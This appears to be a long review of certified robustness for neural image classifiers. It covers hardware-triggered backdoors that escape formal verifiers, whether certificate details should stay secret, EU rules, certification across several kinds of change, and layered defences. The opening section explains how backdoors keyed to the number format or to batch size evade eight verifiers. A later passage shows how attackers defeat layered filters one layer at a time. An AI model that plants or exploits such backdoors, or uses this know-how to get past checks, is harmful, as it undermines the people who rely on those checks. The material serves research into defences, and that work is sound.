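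Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to plant backdoors that are triggered by the computer running the classifier, not by the picture. One of their digit classifiers was 98% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics card with the same software each time, was 0.1% accurate when it processed one picture at a time and 98% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

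They then tested whether eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, could detect the backdoors. All of them detected the easiest backdoor based on the order of operations, but none detected the hardest one or the backdoor based on the number format. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so it shows a gap in the verifiers more than an immediate danger. The one based on the number format worked in practice. An attacker must supply or tamper with the model to use such a backdoor, and must know something about the computers that will run it, so the risk is greatest for companies that buy models.

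Rounded interval arithmetic does not solve this problem. It produces an interval that contains the exact mathematical result, but the deployed network may add the numbers in a different order and return a value outside that interval. Szász and colleagues have no general fix, but they say bound-based verification would work if the deployed network always performed the same operations in the same order and the verifier followed that order with the same number format and rounding.

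Meeting this condition has drawbacks. Systems that force exactly repeatable results lose speed and take considerable engineering work, according to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations across different hardware. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point and so makes rounding errors easier to bound. Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to stay very small when no layer can magnify them much, which may give these networks an advantage. Researchers are still working on the problem, including in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

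## Should the details of a certified defence be kept secret?

A sound certificate holds however much the attacker knows, so secrecy adds no protection within the certified radius. Secrecy can make attacks harder only outside that radius, and how much harder depends on what the developer withholds and who the attacker is.

### What each detail gives away

A developer could withhold the kind and size of change that the certificate covers, the radius for each input, the class probabilities (the share of votes each label receives), and the model's weights.

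An attacker gains little from knowing which kind of change a certificate covers. If it covers ℓ2 changes, the attacker learns that nobody has proved anything about rotations, but could discover a weakness to rotations by trying a few, as Engstrom and colleagues did. The norm is also easy to guess, because each certification method works best with one or two norms.

Knowing the certified radius for each input helps an attacker a little, but withholding it hinders only black-box attackers, because a white-box attacker can compute it by running the certifier.

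Even a black-box attacker can work out the radius if the system returns class probabilities. The only other number in the smoothing formula is the noise level σ, which most published experiments set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Because the radius is proportional to σ, a wrong guess multiplies every radius by the same factor, and the attacker can still rank the pictures correctly from weakest to strongest. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the attacker assumes 0.75, a radius of 0.64 comes out as 0.96. Rounding the probabilities hides little. If σ is 0.5 and the system reports the top class's probability as 90%, rounded to the nearest whole percent, the radius is between 0.63 and 0.66.

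The radius is even easier to work out for Lipschitz networks. Anyone who sees the scores and knows the network's Lipschitz constant, which is often 1, can calculate the radius with a single division.

An attacker can also use class probabilities directly to estimate which direction leads to a wrong answer, by making a small change to the input and seeing whether the model's confidence falls. A label alone shows only whether the answer has changed. Probabilities also show which wrong label is closest, and they make better training data for a substitute model.

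If the system returns only labels, an attacker can still submit noisy copies of a picture and count how often each label comes back. This measures a slightly different model, because the service adds its own noise, but the counts show roughly how close the picture is to a change of label. This might take hundreds of queries per picture, and an attacker could use those for an ordinary black-box attack instead.

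Qu and colleagues' experiments showed that the weights help an attacker most. A company can withhold them if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't rely on keeping them secret if the model runs on customers' phones or in their cars. Even without the weights, an attacker can get part of the same benefit from a substitute model.

### The proposal to release only the answer

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues argue that developers should treat certificates and class probabilities as "highly confidential". Hiding the radius alone would not stop anyone who has the probabilities, so they want a system to return only the predicted label. They expect this to be unpopular, since users probably see a certificate or a probability as a measure of confidence that should accompany the answer. In their later position paper, Cullen and colleagues say that only people with trusted access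 to the model should see certificates.

They accept that a determined attacker could build a substitute model, but expect this to take much more effort than attacking a system that releases its certificates. They left testing the measure to future work, so how much more effort is unknown. Their own attack never succeeded within a certified radius, so they go too far when they write that certificates provide "illusory" security if the attacker knows or can reconstruct them.

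Spoofed certificates are another reason to withhold the radius, because a user who saw a large radius might trust a wrong answer more. The position paper adds that a radius of 2 means little by itself, since every other picture in a dataset might lie within that distance, or none might. For most users, it would be enough to know whether the system certified the answer at its advertised radius or abstained.

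An attacker can also learn from abstentions. If a system answers a picture and then abstains on a slightly altered copy, the radius has fallen below the threshold and a change of label may be near. To hide this, a provider could pass uncertified inputs to a fallback that replies in the same form, although a longer delay might reveal the switch.

### Planning for an attacker who knows the design

The usual objection to secrecy comes from cryptography. Anderson explains in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the opponent knows how a system works and lacks only the key. This assumption is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set it out in 1883. A key is a better secret than a design because its owner can replace it quickly if it leaks, whereas a leaked design takes years to replace and everyone who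 uses it loses protection at once.

Anderson gives the example of the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. They had been in use for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Certificates satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle within their radius. In smoothing, the closest thing to a key is the random noise for the next query. An attacker must not be able to predict this noise, and the system can easily replace it each time. The weights make a poor key because retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and an attack built on leaked weights may still work on the new model, since adversarial examples often transfer between models.

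Machine-learning researchers learned a similar lesson from defences without proofs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defences from one conference whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attackers. Seven worked by making the model's gradients misleading or unusable, for example through random changes to the input. This stopped standard attacks without making the model's answers any more stable. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each type of obstacle and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two, both forms of adversarial training, held up as their developers had claimed.

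One of the broken defences resized and padded each picture at random. It kept 33% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack, and they had dismissed a more thorough attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues knew how the defence made its random choices but not which ones it would make. They looked for perturbations that worked on average over those choices, and accuracy fell to zero. The developers of another broken defence had credited its success partly to keeping such choices hidden.

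Athalye and colleagues require anyone who proposes a defence to attack it with full knowledge of how it works. This adaptive testing has become standard for defences without proofs, and researchers now apply it to safeguards for language models too. It matters less for the certified part of a defence, and Athalye and colleagues left two provable defences out of their study. But most of the attacks described so far fall outside the certified radius, where only testing can show how well a model resists them.

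A company can have its defence tested adaptively without publishing everything about it. Athalye and colleagues say the details a defender might keep secret include the weights, the training data and whether the model outputs scores or only the top label. They ask defenders to assume that an attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training method and can send it queries. They add that one defence, which rebuilds a picture from pieces of clean ones, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it does this.

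The two groups disagree more about the value of making an attack take more effort. Cullen and colleagues value secrecy because it has this effect. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their argument is convincing when the attacker can work offline with a copy of the model. An online service can count queries, charge for them and close accounts, so forcing an attacker to make more queries can provide real protection.

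### Which details are worth disclosing

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy adviser, proposed a way to decide such cases in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which Cybersecurity Wiki summarises under the same title. He asks how much attackers and defenders would each gain from disclosure. Disclosure makes sense when it would mainly help defenders, as when outside programmers find and fix bugs, and secrecy when disclosure would mainly help attackers, as with the defences of a military base. If both would gain a great deal, the owner should share the information with selected people. If neither would gain much, the information might as well be public. The model has no numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* points out, and rates each benefit only as high or low.

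The table applies the model to certified defences. The rankings are judgements, because researchers have measured only some of these effects.

| Detail | Help to attackers | Help to defenders and users | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, norm and size of change covered | low | high: they can see what lacks protection | everyone |
| Certified accuracy on test data | low | high: buyers can compare systems | everyone |
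| The certifier's code | low | high: outsiders can find errors | everyone |
| Radius and class probabilities for each input | medium | medium: useful for monitoring and audits | staff and auditors |
| Weights | high | high for testers, low for most users | staff, testers and auditors |
| Noise for the next query | high | none | nobody |

An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains when secrecy lasts. He compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first intruder, but others learn to walk round it if they can try repeatedly, see what happened and tell each other. Secrecy is a poor defence for a public image classifier, because an attacker can send thousands of pictures, see every answer and share the perturbations that work. It should last longer at a staffed airport scanner, where a failed attempt may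 end in arrest.

Swire treats hidden cameras differently, because an attack doesn't reveal where they are. A provider could similarly compute the radius for every query but keep it in its own logs. A series of nearly identical pictures with shrinking radii might mean that somebody is searching for an adversarial example, and the attacker would learn nothing from the log.

Some evidence from ordinary software favours limited disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) reports that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure of a software flaw than after disclosure to a limited group. This finding applies best to disclosing a model's weights or a ready-made adversarial example. A certified radius is less specific than a description of a flaw, since it shows only where an attack won't work.

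Anderson argues that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose that testers have spent t hours finding and fixing a system's flaws. In his model, the rate at which new flaws then appear is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers work at 1/λ of their former speed. But if the testers also worked without the design, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours would have done, and they left more flaws behind. The attackers' rate of success is

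(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as for the open system.

The calculation assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random and that developers fix each one at once. Errors in a certifier's code roughly fit these assumptions. Tobler and colleagues found two in a published certifier, and a developer can correct such errors without retraining the model. Attackers could find them too, so Anderson's result doesn't by itself favour publication. Publishing the code is still better, because a false certificate harms everyone who relies on the code, and users have no other way to check that the program matches the proof.

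*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* observes that ideas borrowed from computer security are especially suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure. Adversarial examples don't fit those ideas well, because one method can produce them in bulk and a developer can't remove them one at a time. Retraining may help, but it invalidates the old certificates. The ideas fit certifier code much better than classifier weights, because publishing weights helps attackers immediately and may not lead to any repair.

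Under Anderson's formula, a developer can also gain from secrecy if its testers have full access and attackers don't. The testers' t hours then count in full, while the attackers are still slowed by a factor of λ, so the attackers' rate of success falls to K/(λt). The testers need to be good, though, and Anderson notes that evaluators paid by the vendor often find fewer flaws than hostile outsiders do. This is a reason to give independent researchers access to the weights under an agreement, even if the public gets only labels.

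Cullen and colleagues want code to be open and certificates to be confidential, and these aims are compatible. Their position paper recommends as a model OpenDP, a public project for privacy software whose contributors check both the code and the proofs behind it.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to state how robust a high-risk system is, but this requirement does not apply yet. High-risk systems include many used in healthcare, hiring and policing. Article 15 requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that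 level.

These articles don't prescribe a norm or a radius. A provider that relied on certification could report its certified accuracy for a stated norm and size, and warn that the guarantee doesn't cover rotations or stickers. The instructions are for the organisations that use the system, and the two articles don't seem to require a radius with every answer. A provider could therefore withhold individual radii and still describe the defence properly.

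In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for setting no measures or thresholds for robustness. They want providers to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. They illustrate the need for this with two medical systems. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier against six adversarial attacks. Another trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams called this robustness, but neither result shows how the system would handle the other kind of change.

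Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed in 2023 to write these standards, but missed their April 2025 deadline. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues described an international series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Its first part, which the European bodies had adopted, is a general overview. The second covers formal methods, including mathematical proofs of robustness, but was not yet a European standard. A third, on adversarial attacks and changes in the data, was still in preparation. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that these documents would be specific enough. Copyright also restricts access to them, so an outsider can't freely check which definition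 of robustness a provider has used.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Danish Standards reports in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. It says that one reason for the postponement was the wish to have standards ready first, and that work on them is continuing.

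NIST's guidance is voluntary in the United States, and its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning doesn't oblige a developer to publish a certificate. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge, among other things, and provides common terms for stating what the attacker in a test could see and do. Cullen and colleagues note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 both call for continuous monitoring. They suggest that a small organisation might satisfy an auditor just by recording its certificates, which it could do without showing them to the people who send queries.

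## Can one model be certified against many kinds of change?

Developers can certify one model against several kinds of change, which is the main alternative to layering separate defences. So far, the combined guarantee usually covers fewer pictures than a specialised one, and widening the guarantee often makes the model less accurate on unaltered pictures.

### How protection against one change can weaken another

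A model is robust to a union of perturbation sets on a given picture if no change from any of the sets alters its answer. The attacker can choose a different kind of change for each picture, so accuracy under the union can't be higher than accuracy under the most damaging single kind, and it can be much lower. For example, a model that resists only ℓ1 changes on half the pictures and only ℓ∞ changes on the other half scores 50% against each kind and zero against the union.

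*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a simple artificial task to show how two kinds of robustness can conflict. Each input has one strong feature, usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features that are mostly random but lean slightly towards the right class.

Suppose 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Their sum is then typically about 300 for the first class and −300 for the second, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is a reliable guide to the class. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06 can barely change the strong feature, but can shift every weak one and move their sum from 300 to −300.

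A model therefore needs the strong feature to resist ℓ∞ changes and the weak ones to resist ℓ1 changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on this task, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved a similar conflict between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They acknowledge that real data are much more complex.

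Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a milder conflict. A model trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 was 71% accurate under that attack, but only 16% accurate when the attacker could choose an ℓ1 change of up to 7.8 instead. Training on the more harmful of the two attacks for each picture raised accuracy against an attacker with that choice to 61%. With no conflict, it could have reached 66%, the score of a model trained only against ℓ1 changes. On MNIST, a model trained against three norms kept only about half its accuracy, partly because training had masked its gradients, which weakened the attacks used in training.

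A model that is robust to several kinds of change, whichever one the attacker chooses, isn't always robust to mixtures of them. One CIFAR-10 model was 66% accurate when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ change or a rotation and shift. When the attacker could combine the two, splitting the limit between them, accuracy fell to 56%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 84% to 63%.

Recent tests still find large gaps in robustness between norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten public robust models, worst-case robustness over several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below ℓ∞ robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranked one model first against ℓ∞ changes and in the bottom half against other norms, but several ImageNet models ranked near the top in all four norms tested. Both studies measured resistance to attacks and did not certify robustness.

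### Two guarantees that imply others

Certificates in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms together can imply a guarantee for every norm between them. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) worked out how large this guarantee is.

For an input with two values, the ℓ1 region is a diamond and the ℓ∞ region is a square. Suppose each shape's corners stick out past the other's sides. A rubber band stretched around both shapes would enclose them and the gaps between them. This enclosed region is their convex hull.

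If the boundary between two labels is flat and misses both shapes, then both lie on the same side of it, so it must also miss the gaps. The guarantee then extends to the whole convex hull. A curved boundary could bend into a gap, so in general only the diamond and square are safe. The hull contains exactly the changes that an attacker can make by using part of the limit on an ℓ1 change and the rest on an ℓ∞ change. This explains why Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing these two norms gives an attacker no advantage against a model with flat boundaries.

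Let ε1 and ε∞ be the two certified radii, with neither region inside the other. The hull guarantees an ℓp radius of at least

ε1^(1/p) × ε∞^(1 − 1/p)

which for the ℓ2 norm is √(ε1 × ε∞). The number of values in the picture does not appear in this formula, so the guarantee does not shrink at higher resolutions.

For a CIFAR-10 picture with an ℓ1 radius of 2 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the implied ℓ2 radii are:

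| What is known | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ certificate only | 0.008 |
| ℓ1 certificate only | 0.036 |
| Both certificates, boundary of any shape | 0.037 |
| Both certificates, flat boundary | 0.125 |

Having both certificates therefore helps very little unless the boundary is flat. A ReLU network divides the space of possible pictures into many regions and computes weighted sums within each one, so the boundaries between labels are flat inside a region but can bend where two regions meet. Croce and Hein trained networks to keep these boundaries and the edges of the regions far from the training pictures in both norms.

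They then used existing verifiers to check robustness in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. On CIFAR-10, their network had a certified accuracy of 35% against the union of the three, while no earlier method they tested exceeded 2%. The attacks they tried left 36% of pictures correctly classified, so a better verifier could hardly have improved the result. But accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 53%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network of the same kind. The loss was smaller on German traffic signs, where accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and certified accuracy was 48%.

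### Training for several norms

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) extends interval-based training to more than one norm. Its simplest methods compute separate worst-case losses for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, then train on the sum or the larger of the two. The best results came from also penalising differences between the network's worst-case margins in the two norms, for pictures it can already certify in one of them. This helps the network improve in the second norm without losing its protection in the first.

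The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ1.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Both norms from the start | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| ℓ∞ first, then both norms | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

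The last method has the highest union score, 25.8 percentage points above that of ℓ∞ training alone. (The abstract mistakenly gives 25.8% as the score itself.) Training for both norms from the start seems the better choice, because its union accuracy is three points lower but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is nine points higher. Both methods, however, are much less accurate on unaltered pictures than ℓ2 training.

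In the last row, the union score is only one point below the lowest single-norm score, so the network mostly certifies the same pictures in all three norms. Tramèr and Boneh saw something similar when they tested networks with attacks, and suggested that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the change.

When the permitted changes are smaller, certifying a model against more kinds of change may not reduce its accuracy relative to ℓ∞ training. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 categories, one of Jiang and colleagues' simpler methods raised union accuracy from 13% to 24%. It also raised certified ℓ∞ accuracy from 19% to 26% and ordinary accuracy from 28% to 31%, though all these figures are still low.

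Training for two norms also improved certificates for changes outside them. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy over three sets of small geometric and colour changes rose from 28% with ℓ∞ training to between 32% and 35%. For patches of 2 by 2 pixels, certified accuracy rose from zero to 16% with the best method. The reverse works less well. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained for geometric changes lacked robustness across several norms.

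*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) addresses several norms by combining specialised parts within one model and choosing among them for each input. It raised accuracy under a union of three attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, from about 16% to 18%. These figures are measurements without a certificate, and they suggest that the problem remains hard even when developers do not require a proof.

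### Rotation, blur and colour

A certificate for rotation or colour can cover changes that are very large in any norm, because the attacker controls only a few numbers, such as an angle or a brightness level. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomised smoothing to certify such changes. To protect against brightness changes, for example, the system brightens or darkens many copies of the picture by random amounts and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

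The proof is simplest when making a change twice has the same effect as making it once by a different amount. For example, brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. So if an attacker changes the brightness, the brightness levels of the random copies have a different average but the same spread. The overlap argument from ordinary smoothing then gives a certified range of brightness changes.

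If the random brightness shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the winning label gets at least 90% of the votes, no shift of up to 0.3 × 1.28, or about 0.38, can change the label. On a full-sized photograph, a shift of 0.38 has an ℓ2 size of about 150, far beyond the radius of about 1 that ordinary smoothing can certify. Similar reasoning works for contrast, Gaussian blur, sideways shifts and combinations of these.

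Rotation is harder because software has to estimate values at points between the original pixels. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees therefore gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30. Li and colleagues instead sample closely spaced angles across the permitted range and compute an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each. They also prove an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between a picture at any angle in the range and the nearest sampled picture. If every certified radius is larger than that limit and every sampled picture gets the same label, that label is certified for the whole range.

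The table shows their results on ImageNet. An ordinary model was 74% accurate on the unaltered test pictures. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attacks tried.

| Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed model under attack | Ordinary model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70% | 70% | 18% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61% | 68% | 0% |
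| Gaussian blur | 52% | 53% | 8% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50% | 69% | 46% |
| Rotation of up to 30 degrees | 30% | 38% | 37% |
| Enlarging or shrinking by up to 30% | 26% | 36% | 50% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast, over smaller ranges | 33% | 47% | 4% |
| Rotation of up to 30 degrees and brightness up to 20% | 27% | 37% | 21% |

The benefit depends heavily on the kind of change. The brightness certificate covers nearly as many pictures as an ordinary model gets right without an attack. For rotation and resizing, the developer gains a proof but little or no measured robustness. Under attack, the smoothed model did only about one point better than the ordinary one on rotation and 13 points worse on resizing.

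The eight certificates in the table also don't all belong to one model, because Li and colleagues chose the kind of random change to suit each threat. A vote over brightened copies, for example, has no certificate against rotation. Defending against an attacker who can combine changes requires a joint certificate, and these cover fewer pictures. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 20% for small shifts, blur, brightness and contrast together, but only 6% for a combination of contrast, brightness and shifts over wider ranges.

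Rotation certificates take much more computation than brightness certificates. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random copies per picture for brightness. For rotation on CIFAR-10, they sampled 556 angles and allowed up to 10,000 noisy copies for each, a maximum of over five million runs of the network per picture. In practice they needed far fewer, because they stopped as soon as each angle had clearly passed or any angle had failed. The system also has to black out everything outside a central circle, which removes about a fifth of a square picture.

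These certificates assume that the attacker applies the exact formula for the change. To allow for an imprecise attacker, Li and colleagues also certified combinations that include a further ℓ2 change of up to 0.05. This allowance is very small. Just saving a rotated ImageNet picture in an ordinary image file typically adds an ℓ2 change of about 0.4, because the file format rounds each value to the nearest grey level.

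Later work certifies models against more kinds of change. *GSmooth* (2022) produced the first non-zero certified accuracy for several of them, including zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation. Changes in weather or facial features are harder to certify because no simple formula describes them. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to represent such changes, while earlier methods used the internal representations of image generators. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) certifies larger changes by following the directions in which realistic pictures vary. The scope of such a certificate is harder to check. If the chosen representation of fog doesn't match real fog, a correct proof may still not cover what a camera sees.

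### Is a narrow certificate worth having?

No certificate described here covers every change that an attacker might make. Cullen and colleagues warn that guarantees can become security theatre, and they fear that developers will become complacent and stop improving their models. They answer the objection that certificates are still tools for specialists by saying that even specialists need clear statements of scope, and that managers who don't understand the details may also rely on certificates.

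Their main evidence is an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what published results can reveal about any one person. They cite a 2009 warning that companies could use privacy guarantees as advertising, and later research on how explanations of privacy protection affect people's confidence in it. They present no comparable study of robustness certificates, so they haven't shown how often people misunderstand the certificates or whether such misunderstandings lead companies to drop other defences.

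Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend narrow certificates. They regard resistance to small ℓ_p changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and as a foundation for resistance to other changes. They acknowledge that few companies use certified defences and that the usual threat model is unrealistic, because real attackers need not stay within a norm and many can't control every pixel.

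The minimum-requirement argument is persuasive when the radius is small enough that no change within it should alter the answer. Resistance to rotation does little to protect a model if an attacker can reverse its decision with an invisible change. The evidence that norm-based robustness is a foundation for resisting other changes is mixed. Li and colleagues build rotation certificates out of ℓ2 certificates, and Jiang and colleagues' multi-norm training improved geometric robustness, but Engstrom and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training on MNIST made a model much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Norm-based certificates are therefore useful building blocks, but a developer can't assume that training for them will help against other changes.

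Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory, provided that inputs with different labels are far enough apart. This is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's proof, because the classes in their artificial task overlap. For a union of changes, inputs would have to be far enough apart that no two pictures with different labels could become identical after one permitted change to each. A good model can exist under these conditions, but current training methods may not find it.

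Their strongest argument is that a certificate ends the cycle of new attacks and new defences for the kind of attack it covers. The more certifiable of the two CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma compared was a few points less accurate, but no future attack within the ℓ∞ limit can bring its accuracy on the checked pictures below 64%.

For security, that guarantee seems worth a small loss of accuracy but not a large one, since an attacker who can rotate or recolour the picture can avoid the certified region. The two papers mostly agree about the mathematics but differ over whether certificates do more good than harm in use. Researchers could test part of that question by giving security teams the same model with different descriptions of its guarantee and seeing which teams remove their other safeguards.

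## When are several defences safer than one?

Several defences are safer than one if few attacks can get past all of them. This depends less on the number of defences than on whether they fail on different attacks. Security engineers call the use of multiple layers of protection "defence in depth".

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and any layer can block an input. If the layers fail independently, a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely, and together they miss

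0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attack in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer also misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, it still misses 10% overall. Together, though, the three layers miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5% of attacks, fifty times as many as before. More layers with the same weakness could never bring this below 5%. A developer who tested each layer separately would find that it stopped 90% of attacks in both cases, and so couldn't tell the two systems apart. Even if only 0.1% of attacks defeated all three layers, the combined miss rate would roughly double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

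*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail at once 10% of the time, and a single measure that failed 1% of the time would be safer than the ten combined.

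False alarms also add up. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless inputs, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or nearly 3%. A service with a million harmless requests a day would turn away almost 30,000, instead of the 10,000 a single layer would block. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) simulated four layers of protection for government chatbots and found that they raised false alarms on 13.8% of harmless inputs. Flagging doubtful inputs instead of blocking them cut the effective rate to 2.9%.

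A system can also require more than one alarm before it blocks an input. The table compares three rules, assuming each layer misses 10% of attacks and independently raises a false alarm on 1% of benign inputs.

| The system blocks an input if | Attacks missed if layers are independent | Attacks missed if 5% defeat every layer | Honest inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| any layer raises an alarm | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
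| at least two layers do | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| all three layers do | 27% | 19% | 0.0001% |

The strictest rule, which blocks an input if any layer flags it, misses far fewer attacks than a majority vote when the layers fail independently. When the layers share a weakness, it misses only slightly fewer attacks than the vote and still blocks 100 times as many honest inputs.

### Why averages understate the danger

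Layers can fail together even if their developers shared nothing, because some attacks are hard for any defence to detect. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula for the author and the checker of a program, based on earlier research into software reliability. It also works for two layers. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that the two layers miss a particular attack x, and suppose that chance alone decides whether they miss it together. The share of all attacks that both layers miss is then

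(average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same attacks are hard for both layers to stop, and negative if attacks that are hard for one are easy for the other.

Suppose half of all attacks are of type P and half of type Q. In every pair of layers below, each layer misses 10% of attacks on average.

| Pair of layers | Both miss, type P | Both miss, type Q | Both miss, average |
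|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10% of P and 10% of Q | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each misses 2% of P and 18% of Q | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| One misses 2% of P and 18% of Q, the other the reverse | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

An attacker who knows about the second pair will use only type Q and succeed at twice the average rate. The third pair does better than independent layers, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one type over the other. Ghanem credits two reliability researchers, Littlewood and Miller, with showing that deliberately different methods can do better than independent ones. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that this kind of probabilistic reasoning is valid for security as well as for accidental faults.

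Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each new attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing all three layers, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, which the attacker can then reuse or share. The search is much shorter if the system reveals which layer blocked an input. An attacker who can defeat one layer at a time, while still passing the earlier ones, needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all.

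A miss rate measured on a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence of how well a system will withstand an attacker who searches for an input that gets past every layer. Developers need to test the whole system with adaptive attacks that target all its layers at once.

### Two certified models that must agree

If the layers of a defence are certified models, a developer can prove a guarantee for the whole system without assuming that the layers are independent. Suppose two certified models both label an unaltered picture correctly, and the system answers only if they agree and otherwise abstains. Let A be the set of changes to that picture covered by the first model's certificate, and B the set covered by the second's. For any change in A or B, at least one model still gives the right label, so the system either answers correctly or abstains.

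If an attacker makes a change in A, the first model still gives the right label. The system answers correctly if the second model agrees and abstains if it doesn't. The same is true of a change in B, with the models' roles reversed. If the change is in both A and B, both models give the right label, so the system answers correctly.

No change in either A or B can therefore make the system give a wrong answer, but the system guarantees a right answer only for changes in both sets. Each model alone would guarantee a right answer throughout its own set. Requiring the models to agree rules out errors for more changes, but it also gives an attacker more ways to make the system abstain and overload whatever handles the rejected inputs.

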